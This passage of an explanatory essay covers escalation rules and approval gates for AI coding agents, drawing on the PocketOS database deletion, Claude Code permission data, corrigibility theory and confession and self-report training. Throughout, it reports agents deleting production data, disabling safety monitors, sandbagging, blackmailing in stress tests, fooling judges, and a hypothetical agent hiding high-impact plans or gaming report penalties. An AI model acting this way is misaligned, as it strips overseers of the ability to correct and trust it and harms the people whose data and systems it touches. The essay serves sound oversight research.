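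The three-block limit is a backstop against an agent that keeps trying, but it is too loose to serve as an escalation rule, because a deletion that the classifier wrongly allows never reaches a person. An "ask" rule is firmer for particular commands, and Anthropic also offers a "deny" rule, which blocks a command even if the user has asked for it in the conversation. Both rules recognise a command by its wording, so they can miss one that nobody thought to list.

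An organisation can distribute settings to all its developers, who can add to the classifier's rules but can't remove any. A developer can still weaken the organisation's ordinary block rules by adding an "allow" entry, which the classifier treats as an exception to them. Only the strictest category of rule can't be weakened this way. The classifier also ignores any of its settings stored in a project's folder, because otherwise a downloaded project could set its own permissions.

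An administrator can also remove the built-in rules by accident. A custom list must include a marker that stands for the defaults. If the administrator leaves it out, the custom list replaces the built-in rules, which cover production deployments among other things. Nothing would appear to break, and the agent would just be blocked less often.

### Gates further from the model

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for a check, from a guard beside the model to the service that finally carries out the command. A check near the model can take account of the task but is less able to stop an action, because the command may reach the service by another route. Checks near the service are hard to avoid, but often the only information available to them is a valid credential. A sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the computer it runs on, can prevent the program from erasing a disk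 but can't check whether the user wanted an email sent.

The PocketOS deletion fits this pattern. A check inside the coding tool could have had details of the agent's task, which was to fix a login problem in a test environment, but not of what was on the storage volume. Railway's systems could identify the volume but had no information about the task, only a token that permitted the deletion. Surapani and colleagues recommend using several layers and asking the owner to approve again only for high-risk actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

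A gate at the service must also be able to identify the person to ask. In a 2026 survey that Surapani and colleagues cite, only 28% of organisations could trace an agent's actions to a responsible person across all their systems. In the others, a gate might correctly hold a dangerous command but have nobody to send the report to.

### Credentials the agent never holds

If the only token that allowed deletion at PocketOS had been on a device the founder carried, the agent's misunderstanding would have led to an error message, and no classifier would have had to recognise the danger.

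*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system built on this principle. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest listing the files, websites and tools its task requires. The system then creates an environment that provides only what the manifest lists. If the manifest doesn't mention network access, the environment has no function for connecting to a network. A separate gateway holds all passwords and keys and carries out approved requests, so the agent never has a credential it could copy or misuse.

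The manifest also lists the actions a human has to confirm, such as sending an email, deploying software or transferring money. This makes escalation part of the agent's permission to run. But the agent submits the manifest, so someone has to check that the list is complete.

The layered approach of Surapani and colleagues starts with an agent that has general abilities and tries to catch each misuse, so a forgotten check allows misuse. In AgenticOS, a forgotten manifest entry makes an action unavailable, which is safer but stops legitimate work. Flexible agents are useful because nobody has to foresee every step, and a manifest removes part of that advantage. Zhao and colleagues also leave open how to engineer the agent's environment. They assume that manifests, policies and human approvals come from a trusted management system, so whoever controls that system can still change the rule.

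Keeping credentials with a person gives the strongest guarantee of the five but takes the most human time. It suits actions rare enough for someone to handle each one. If the agent needs the credential ten times a day, sooner or later somebody will save it in a file to avoid the repeated requests, and the company will have the same weakness PocketOS had.

### When users switch the rule off

Users have reason to disable a rule that keeps interrupting them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Five per cent had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

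A quarter of interactive sessions also start with the permission checks off, so overrides can matter more than the quality of the gate. Suppose a gate catches 89% of the dangerous commands it checks, but a quarter of all dangerous commands occur in sessions where it is off. Overall, it catches about 67%. Improving the gate to catch 99% of the commands it checks would raise the overall rate to 74%, while persuading everyone to leave the original gate on would raise it to 89%.

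Auto mode reduces the temptation to bypass checks by requesting approval less often. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a software company, adopted it because constant requests were driving engineers to bypass the checks altogether. Surapani and colleagues make the general point that people who are asked to renew their approval too often respond by granting broad, permanent permissions.

Auto mode suspends over-broad permission rules but doesn't delete them, so they apply again as soon as the user leaves it. Someone who switches to manual mode to watch a delicate task more closely may therefore get less protection. If they once allowed all Python programs, Claude Code will run the next one without asking them or checking it with the classifier.

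The rule should be harder to switch off when other people would bear the loss. A hobbyist who turns off the checks on a personal project mostly risks their own work. At PocketOS, the car-rental firms whose bookings disappeared had no say in how the founder's tools were configured. In a company, the person using the agent often isn't the one responsible for the database, and shouldn't be able to waive a protection that exists for someone else. In Claude Code, administrators can disable the mode that skips the checks, and their "deny" rules apply even when that mode is on.

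A rule that nobody can override is also dangerous, since the gate may fail during an emergency when the agent has to act. Narrow overrides are safer. In auto mode, a user can clear many blocks by naming the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval covers only that action. For example, "you can force-push" is too vague, so the user has to name the branch whose history the agent will overwrite.

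An escalation rule can also treat the hold and the report separately. A user in a hurry could waive the hold and let the action go ahead at once, while the gate still sends a report, including the waiver, to the person responsible for the system. This wouldn't prevent the irreversible deletion of a database, but if someone were waiving the hold every day, the team would find out before the habit led to an accident.

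### What silence means

If an overseer receives no reports for a month, the agent may have made no high-impact decisions, or the trigger may have missed them. The reports may also have gone to the mailbox of someone who has left the company, or a user may have turned the rule off. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened internal monitoring during coding work and, in several other cases, launched software with no monitoring running.

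Silence is weaker evidence of a failure when a rule is supposed to fire rarely. Suppose a working rule sends a report every ten days on average, at random times, and the overseer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the channel is dead. By Bayes' theorem, that probability rises to about 17% after 30 days of silence. If a working rule would send only one report a year on average, it rises to just 1.1% over the same period. A well-tuned rule for rare disasters could therefore be dead for months before the silence gave anyone reason to suspect it.

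A regular "nothing to report" message solves much of this problem. If the gate sends one every morning, a missing message exposes a dead channel within a day, even if real reports are rare. People are bad at noticing messages that don't arrive, so a separate program should raise an alarm when one is missing.

The message has to come from the gate and follow the same route as a real report, because a message from the agent would prove only that the agent is running. It should also contain a count, such as "412 actions checked, none escalated", which the overseer can compare with the records of the service where the actions took place. If the cloud provider logged 415 actions, three of them reached it without passing through the gate. But the counts can match even if the trigger scored a dangerous action as harmless.

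The gate can also fail to respond, and the designer has to decide what the agent may do then. Claude Code treats the absence of an answer as a refusal. If the server that reviews actions returns no verdict, the action doesn't run. If the agent tries to delete something as important as the user's home directory in auto mode, the user has two minutes to answer a prompt in the terminal, and Claude Code denies the command if nobody does.

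Refusing by default prevents the damage but doesn't alert anyone to the attempt. This matters most when an agent runs unattended. When Anthropic first described auto mode, an unattended run ended once it reached the limit on blocked actions, and an overseer would probably notice that the work had stopped. In the current version, Claude Code refuses the action and the agent continues the rest of its task. Unless the operator has set up another way to answer permission requests, nobody is told that the agent has reached the limit.

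## Removing the AI's reasons to avoid reporting

A gate outside the agent's control is hard for the agent to switch off, but an agent that could achieve its goals better without oversight still has a reason to look for actions the gate doesn't recognise. A designer can also try to remove that reason. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied how to do this for a simpler device, a button that shuts an agent down. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its overseers' attempts to correct it. A corrigible agent also doesn't manipulate its programmers, and it repairs broken safety measures or at least tells the programmers about them.

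### Penalties for concealment

One remedy is to penalize concealment. In the earlier example, Albert would have shown the honest slides if deceiving its programmers had carried a penalty of more than 50 points instead of 10. Soares and colleagues thought this approach generally unsatisfactory. An agent whose goal differs from the one its programmers intended still gains if they believe nothing is wrong. The penalty only applies to methods that match its definition of deception, so the agent has a reason to search for one that doesn't.

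Suppose Albert loses 1,000 points whenever it fails to text its programmers about a high-impact plan. It could avoid the penalty by sending the text at four in the morning, burying it among 300 messages about trivial matters, or describing the manipulative slides as "a presentation tailored to its audience". If the programmers penalised all three tricks, Albert would look for another.

Soares and colleagues argued that programmers shouldn't build a system that looks for ways to harm them and then rely on it not finding any. They compared penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They granted that simple agents are easy to shut down, but the problem begins when an agent is capable enough to think of disabling the shutdown button or talking people out of pressing it.

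### Paying the agent to report

A designer could reward reports instead of punishing concealment. The model in *Corrigibility* helps to work out how large the reward should be. It has three steps:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent sees which.
3. The agent takes a final action.

The agent gets its ordinary utility unless somebody presses the button, in which case it gets a fixed utility for shutting down. The agent will give up something it values to make a press less likely if this fixed utility is too low (Theorem 1), or more likely if it is too high (Theorem 2).

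Soares and colleagues proved these theorems for shutdown, and the following example adapts them to reports. A review by the overseer replaces the press of the shutdown button, and h is the value of a reviewed plan to the agent. An unreviewed plan has a value of 100. Hiding the plan or provoking a review reduces this value by 5, but only if no review takes place, as in the original model.

| The agent's choice | Chance of review | Expected utility |
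|---|---|---|
| Leave the channel alone | 0.5 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5h = 50 + 0.5h |
| Hide the plan | 0.1 | 0.9 × 95 + 0.1h = 85.5 + 0.1h |
| Provoke a review | 0.9 | 0.1 × 95 + 0.9h = 9.5 + 0.9h |

The agent hides the plan if h is below 88.75 and provokes a review if h is above 101.25. The designer has to set h between these values, and the range narrows as the agent loses less by interfering. If hiding and provoking each reduce the agent's payoff by 1 instead of 5, h has to be between 97.75 and 100.25.

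If the plan is worth 1,000, the agent hides it unless the reward h is at least 988.75. With a reward of 95, which works for the plan worth 100, the agent would get 905 from hiding this plan and 547.5 from leaving the channel alone. With the same reward and a plan worth only 10, it would get 86 from provoking a review and 52.5 from leaving the channel alone. A fixed reward therefore produces an agent that provokes reviews of minor plans and hides its most important ones, which is the opposite of what an escalation rule is meant to achieve.

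Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found both kinds of failure when they trained small language models by trial and error. In one task, a model judged whether a Python function was correct. It received a fixed reward for answering "correct", and nobody checked that answer. It received a reward for answering "buggy" only if it also supplied an input that made the function fail. Answering "correct" about a buggy function is like telling an overseer that there is nothing to report.

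Before this training, the two code models found a working input in 71% and 74% of their attempts. They stayed honest about buggy functions if the expected reward for an attempt was higher than the reward for "correct". When the expected reward was well below that level, training usually taught models to bluff. When it was three times the reward for "correct", the code models called about half of the correct functions buggy. This didn't happen when it was twice the reward for "correct", so the safe range was wider than in the worked example. But the stakes in this task never changed, and the worked example fails when stakes change.

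### Making the agent indifferent to review

The right reward for a report equals whatever the plan would have been worth without a review, so it differs from plan to plan. Utility indifference, a technique devised by Stuart Armstrong, calculates it automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues examined, the agent receives an adjustment if somebody presses the button:

adjustment = (expected ordinary utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody does)

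Suppose a review would leave the agent with 40 points. The adjustment adds 60 points if the agent's plan is worth 100 and 960 if it is worth 1,000, so the total equals the plan's worth. With the adjustment, hiding the 100-point plan gives the agent 95 points whether or not a review takes place, while leaving the reporting channel alone gives it 100. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent won't give up any points, however few, just to raise or lower the chance that the button will be pressed.

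Unfortunately, the agent also won't give up anything to keep the button working. Their example is an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site and makes no effort to ensure that the machines stop when somebody presses the button. An agent would likewise leave a reporting channel broken, even if the repair took only 0.1 points' worth of time away from its task and raised the value of a review from −1,000 to 50.

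- Repairing the channel: 99.9 without a review, and 50 + (99.9 − 50) = 99.9 with one.
- Leaving it broken: 100 without a review, and −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 with one.

The agent won't repair a broken reporting channel, because the adjustment compensates it for the damage. For the same reason, it won't use any resources to pass the reporting rule to other agents it creates. Soares and colleagues thought this would be hard to fix, since the compensation is central to the technique. Armstrong's version avoids the problem, but the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles. The agent's lack of incentive matters less if people maintain the channel, but they may not know about every new agent that should be using it.

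Utility indifference also gives an agent a reason to "manage the news". Suppose an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, it expects 5 points. If it first builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, it expects 10, because when the button is pressed, the adjustment gives the agent what it would expect if the button weren't pressed, and the button now goes unpressed only on heads. Under an escalation rule, an agent might arrange for a review whenever its work went badly, or even do some damage to make sure it was reviewed. Soares and colleagues suggested that changing how the agent reasons about what would have happened might solve this, but they didn't have a solution.

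### Agents that care about the outcome

*Corrigibility* covers agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that apply more widely.

The First Theorem is that an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers the button pressed. This holds under fairly mild conditions, such as that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and has no objection to interfering with the button as such.

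The Second Theorem makes such preferences hard to avoid. In Thornley's example, an agent prefers discovering more facts to fewer, and can discover between zero and five in either a short run or a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run.

Under the Third Theorem, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. A useful agent has to be patient in this way, so it will sometimes make large sacrifices to control the shutdown button.

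Similar reasoning should apply to reviews. An agent that compares its plans with and without a review will usually prefer one or the other, and a patient agent will work to cause or avoid the review accordingly.

Thornley intended the theorems as a guide to solutions, since an agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. One condition it could violate is completeness, which requires the agent either to prefer one of any two options or to consider them exactly equal. An agent with incomplete preferences might have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if the long run became slightly better. It might then be unwilling to give anything up for a longer run or for a plan that escapes review. Thornley was still exploring this idea and found no condition that designers could clearly drop while keeping the agent useful.

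### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) ranks reporting above the task. The agent has five separate utilities. Deference, which means waiting for human approval, has the largest weight, followed by keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure of deference.

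Leaving aside the switch, suppose the weights are 430 for deference, 220 for truth, 210 for avoiding irreversible effects and 1 for the task, whose score can range from −100 to 100. Waiting scores +1 on deference and acting without approval scores −1, so acting without approval loses 860 points relative to waiting. The most it could gain is 440 on truth, 210 on irreversible effects and 200 on the task, for a total of 850.

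The ranking depends on the limit on the task's value. If that value could range from −1,000 to 1,000, the possible gain would be 2,650, and the agent might act alone. The designer has to cap the task's value in advance, and the agent then can't distinguish between successes above the cap.

Nayebi proved that in a one-step game, the agent waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the switch alone, even if the human makes mistakes. Over many steps, any agents it creates inherit the same five utilities, which addresses one weakness of utility indifference. If the agent learns its utilities imperfectly, the guarantee becomes an upper limit on the probability of a violation. With the weights above, the one-step limit is about 9% if the agent plans perfectly and the error in its total utility is at most 0.1 points. Wider gaps between the weights would lower this limit.

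This agent waits for approval before every action, even renaming a file. An escalation rule would apply the deference utility only to high-impact decisions, so it would still need a trigger, and the agent might prefer plans that fell just short of it. Nayebi acknowledges that the design isn't ready for use in today's language models. Nayebi also proved that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, and the proof that this one does more good than harm assumes a vigilant overseer who stops the agent whenever going ahead looks worse than shutting down.

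### Whether Albert should know about the messages

In all these models, the agent's incentives depend on what it believes about being reviewed. If Albert doesn't know that its calculations set off text messages, it has no reason to give up 5 points to avoid them. In *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, Reay asked whether a young AI should know about the messages, and gave the example of a test in which the programmers had leaked the news about Bertram themselves. The programmers would learn more from the test if Albert didn't suspect anything.

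One commenter thought Albert should know about the channel. Albert values being open with its programmers, and if it didn't know about the channel, it would underestimate how open it already was. It might try to build another channel, lose awareness of that one too, and try again in confusion. Someone else replied that hiding one channel doesn't require hiding any others Albert builds, so the programmers could welcome whatever Albert chose to tell them and keep the hidden channel as a minimum.

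Knowing about the channel could change how Albert thinks. A participant worried that Albert might rely on this "telepathy" and stop raising problems through official channels. Albert might also begin to consider high-utility questions only when its programmers were present, or only when they weren't. If predicting the programmers' reaction sends a text message, Albert can avoid sending it by not making the prediction. It might then choose the frightening slides because similar ones had worked before, without making the calculation the rule is meant to catch. A trigger based on actions would be harder to avoid in this way.

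A hidden channel is also hard to keep secret, because the programmers reveal it when they act on information from it. Suppose Albert thinks there is a 1% chance that such a channel exists. Three times, it considers something drastic and a programmer walks in a minute later. If this would happen 10% of the time without a hidden channel and every time with one, Albert should now be about 91% sure that the channel exists. A language model may not need this evidence, since developers publish descriptions of their monitoring and the model may have read them.

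Designers should assume that a capable agent will find out that its high-impact decisions are reported. They could tell it this themselves but keep the exact threshold secret, much as a tax office announces that it audits returns but not how it selects them. An honest agent could then plan openly for the reports, and a dishonest one would find it harder to stay just below the threshold.

### Rewarding honest reports separately

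Developers have tried to directly train a willingness to report into language models. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers a request and then, when asked, writes a "confession". The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and receives another for the admission.

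With this separation, the agent in the worked example would keep its 100 points whether or not it reports, so nobody would have to find the right value of h. But the separation exists only in training. After deployment, a programmer who reads an honest report may stop the plan, so an agent that cares about the plan itself has the same reason to hide it as before.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of its misbehaviour that it did not confess must be higher. If it had misbehaved in half the cases, that share would have been about 9%.

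OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that the model could fool. In one task, the model had to write a letter in a famous chef's voice, alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge, which was bad at counting, often accepted this. During training, the model's answers fooled the judge more often, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures.

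In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can do better by confessing honestly than by lying, because an honest confession is easy to write and check. If an honest attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of success and a trick has a 50% chance, the model can expect more reward from the trick. When it then has to confess, a lie might again fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily point to the trick as proof that it cheated, so the judge is likely to accept an honest confession more than half the time.

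Most failures to confess came from real confusion, such as not noticing a mistake, so confessions would help little with an agent that misjudges the stakes, as the PocketOS agent apparently did. Barak and colleagues also found that a newer round of training improved confessions on most tests but seemed to make them worse on one where the model could underperform on purpose. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a score that would have stopped its release. For an agent like Albert, the motive is the most important part of the report. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer every question honestly and still not mention something nobody thought to ask about.

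### Training on small admissions

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found in *Spilling the Beans* that honesty about small mistakes can carry over to much more serious matters. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave it longer tasks with an objective it was told to keep confidential, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more.

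When questioned afterwards, the untrained model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of secret objectives detected with the share of admissions that were true. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

The training did not significantly change how often the model carried out the secret objective, but it made the model less obedient to its operator's instructions in general. When these conflicted with a user's, compliance with the operator fell from 72% to 61%. Since the order to keep the secret was one of the operator's instructions, Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may reflect weaker obedience rather than greater honesty.

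The researchers also tested what happens when the trainers and the model disagree about what is true. Using hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, they trained it to call its own answers false and the correct answers true. Most of the benefit disappeared, but training the model to say what it apparently believed restored much of it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers usually can't see a model's beliefs, so training based only on behaviour can't directly reward the model for stating them. Developers can reward true answers instead, and the model's best policy is then to say what it thinks is most likely to be true. Training on reports should therefore use cases where both the trainers and the model know what happened.

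Training a model to report could also affect how it does its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is inactive while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model. Li and colleagues similarly had the original GPT-4.1 do the task, then questioned the trained copy about it. The copy detected slightly fewer secret objectives and recovered fewer details, but still did much better than the untrained model.

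### Reporting during the act

Confessions and questioning come after the event, which would have been too late for PocketOS. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool while misbehaving, in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*. They collected about 400 pairs of examples per model from 45 simulated workplaces where an agent had a secret side task. They added a call to the reporting tool alongside every action that served the side task, then trained the agent on the edited examples.

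They tested the agents in 15 other environments, which included writing code with hidden security flaws and managing computer systems. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent completed its secret task undetected.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

The agents almost never reported harmless work. A separate GPT-4.1 monitor, set to a 5% false alarm rate, missed between 38% and 46% of the attacks that the trained agents reported. The agents' advantage was greatest when each step looked normal by itself, such as choosing an expensive flight. The monitor did as well or better when a single command was plainly suspicious, such as downloading malware. Carefully worded instructions could still suppress many of the agents' reports. Combining the agents' reports with the monitor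 gave the best protection.

Training GPT-4.1 to ignore secret tasks reduced its compliance with harmless instructions from its operator from 97% to 4%, apparently because it had learned to ignore any instruction that looked like a side task. Training it to report secret tasks left this compliance largely intact.

This method is the closest of the three to an escalation rule, because a gate could hold any action that came with a report. The agent still has to recognise that it is acting covertly. The PocketOS agent apparently thought it was fixing a login problem, so it would have had nothing to report.

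### Making escalation worth the agent's while

A designer can also leave the agent unchanged and give it a better option than hiding. Wiser Human, a research organisation whose founders come from risk management and software engineering, borrowed this idea from how companies deal with employees who might misuse their access. Even a trusted employee may face a conflict that tempts them to do harm, so a well-run company gives them a way to raise the conflict.

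The researchers used a test from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* in which an agent can blackmail someone to get what it wants. They tried measures such as escalation channels and notices about company rules on ten models, without retraining them. The most effective measure cut the rate of blackmail across all the models from 38.7% to 0.85%. Anthropic designed the scenario as an artificial stress test and knew of no such behaviour in real use when it published the work, so the figures don't predict how often a working agent would choose to escalate.

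Albert's case shows why the quality of the channel matters. In the first set of figures, honesty was worth 40 points because the programmers would follow a slow procedure. Manipulation was worth 90 points, or 80 after the 10-point penalty for deception. An emergency channel that raised the chance of a good future after an honest report to 60% would not be enough, because Albert would choose honesty only if the chance was above 80%. A channel that nobody answers, or that leads back to the same slow committee, would make little difference.

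An agent could also misuse a channel that works well. Wiser Human worries that a future agent might escalate selectively, for example to discredit people who could later limit its autonomy. The overseers would then receive reports that were true but chosen to serve the agent's purposes.

### Stakes that training never reached

Thornley gives two reasons to doubt that training an agent not to interfere with its shutdown button would be enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the particular methods its trainers penalised, and use others, such as a decoy button or a misleading argument. Or it might learn a general aversion to interfering that is too weak to stop it when an unusually good opportunity appears.

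The self-report experiments are encouraging about the first problem. Li and colleagues' model progressed from admitting wrong answers in two-turn exchanges to admitting secret objectives in tasks of 20 to 150 turns. Lee and colleagues trained agents on misbehaviour that the researchers had ordered, but the agents also reported misbehaviour that nobody had ordered, such as leaking confidential information to stop an executive from replacing them.

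There is much less evidence about the second. Suppose training gives Albert an aversion to deceiving its programmers, and a good future is worth 100 points. With the same chances of success as before, honesty is worth 40 points and manipulation is worth 90 minus the aversion, so Albert stays honest if the aversion is worth more than 50 points. If a good future is worth 1,000 points, the aversion has to be worth more than 500. Tests with at most 100 points at stake can't distinguish an aversion of 60 points from one of 600, since Albert passes them either way. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the model's main reason to conceal its objective was an instruction to do so, which they acknowledge may be a weak incentive.

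Lee and colleagues think of reporting as a habit that automatically follows misbehavior and would be hard for the model to suppress. An agent with this habit might report even when the stakes were far higher than in training, because it would never weigh whether to report.

However, some models do seem to consider what they expect to be rewarded for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be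 honest and breaking it to complete a task.

Two copies of a late version of the model held different beliefs about the grader. The copy that believed the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the later version's honesty depended more on what it believed the grader rewards.

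An agent might report reliably throughout training because it expects a reward. It could stop once it concluded that no grader was watching, or that a plan was worth more than any reward it had ever received for a report. For the few decisions that could ruin a company, the trigger for escalation therefore shouldn't depend on the agent's willingness to report, however reliably it reported in training.

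## What the overseer receives and what happens while the AI waits

Even if the agent can't suppress a report, the report helps only if the person who receives it notices what is wrong. In the trial where people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, most of them approved something that could have done serious damage.

### How people review what an agent asks

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Claude Code's classifier also judged the same commands.

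| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had also had a veto, the two together would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier's 89%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is known as approval fatigue, which happens when people who have to approve many mostly harmless actions stop paying attention. But fatigue doesn't explain why testers missed five out of six dangerous commands near the start. Sending fewer prompts would probably help, but people may still miss the danger if all they see is a command.

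The testers had little to lose because they worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. An engineer protecting a database their job depends on might check more carefully. Knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more careful than usual, or led them to assume that nothing could go wrong. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been the quickest to approve them, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline.

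Anthropic's comparison of flagged real sessions avoids the artificial setting, and manual approval also did worse than auto mode there. A model graded the harm in each session, and the gap appeared at every level of severity.

Users reject whole plans far more often than single commands, but a plan can still falsely reassure them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. If a plan only implies that the agent will delete something, approving the plan shouldn't count as approving the deletion.

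Under an escalation rule for rare disasters, an overseer might get one serious report in a month, with no routine prompts around it. The testers in the Anthropic study didn't face that situation, but hospitals have decades of experience with warnings that range from trivial to urgent.

### What hospitals have learned about alerts

Prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, wrong doses and drugs that interact badly. Clinicians override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Depending on the study, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, for example because the patient had already taken the drug safely. Likewise, a high approval rate for an agent's prompts doesn't prove that overseers are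 careless, since most of the commands they review are harmless.

Clinicians might ignore alerts because they have grown used to them, or because they get too many useless ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on about 1.6 million alerts to 112 clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, someone who gets four reminders per visit accepts each one about a third as often as someone who gets one. Clinicians were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

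The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Responses to six newly introduced reminders also didn't decline over time, as they should have if people simply got used to them. The study compared different clinicians and didn't change how many alerts anyone received, so other differences between them may have affected the results. Still, it gives some reason to think that a rare report can keep its effect for years. It also suggests merging duplicates. If an agent tries the same forbidden deletion five times, the overseer should get one report with a count of five.

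Marking the most serious alerts can help get them accepted. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals, only one of which sorted its alerts by severity. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that sorted them and 34% at the other, according to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*. The 100% rate may partly reflect how hard that hospital made it to refuse these alerts.

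A severity label isn't enough, though. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts labelled "very severe". One combination of blood thinners caused almost half of the alerts, and the software didn't account for relevant patient details. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The label meant little because the software applied it too freely, and an agent's "high-impact" label would also mean little if its trigger were poor.

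Timing also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. The user of a coding agent is in the same position when a prompt interrupts their task. For the few decisions that could ruin a company, the report should go to whoever is responsible for the system at risk, because that person has no stake in finishing the agent's task.

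When reports are rare, overseers can lose the skills they need to judge them. An engineer who hasn't touched the database for a year may read a report attentively and still misjudge it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators have when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and recommend rotating overseers and making sure that they keep up their skills, which takes working time even in months without a report.

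### A good report and a bad one

An overseer must be able to decide from the report, perhaps on a phone. The report should state the proposed action, which systems and people it would affect, whether anyone can undo it, what else the agent could do, what relevant information the agent lacks, and what will happen if nobody answers.

Suppose a gate had held the deletion at PocketOS and asked the founder about it. Here is an invented report of the kind that an agent eager to finish might write:

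> The test environment's login is failing because of a mismatched storage volume. A quick, standard fix is to remove the volume and set it up again. Several tasks are waiting on this. Is it OK to proceed?

Here is a better report of the same decision:

> Action: permanently delete one storage volume at Railway.
> Affects: the live customer database, including current bookings.
> Can it be undone? Not by this route, though a deletion through the website can be undone for 48 hours.
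> Access: a token from a file unrelated to the agent's task.
> Agent's reason: to fix a login error in the test environment.
> Alternatives: ask for the correct login, or build a new test environment.
> Not checked: whether the volume belongs only to the test environment, as the agent assumed.
> If nobody answers: the volume stays, and the login error remains.

The first report needn't contain a deliberate lie. The PocketOS agent apparently believed it was deleting test data, so an honest account of its beliefs would also have misled the founder. The second line of the second report would have prevented the accident, but the agent couldn't have written that line because it didn't know the fact.

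### Who should write it

The gate, or the service that would carry out the command, should fill in whatever a program can look up: the exact command, the target, the token and the time allowed to undo it. If the program can't find out what a volume holds, the report should list its contents as unknown, which is a reason to refuse. Only the agent can supply its reason and its doubts, and the report should mark these as the agent's own words. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes give reasons that didn't cause their actions, or hide failures.

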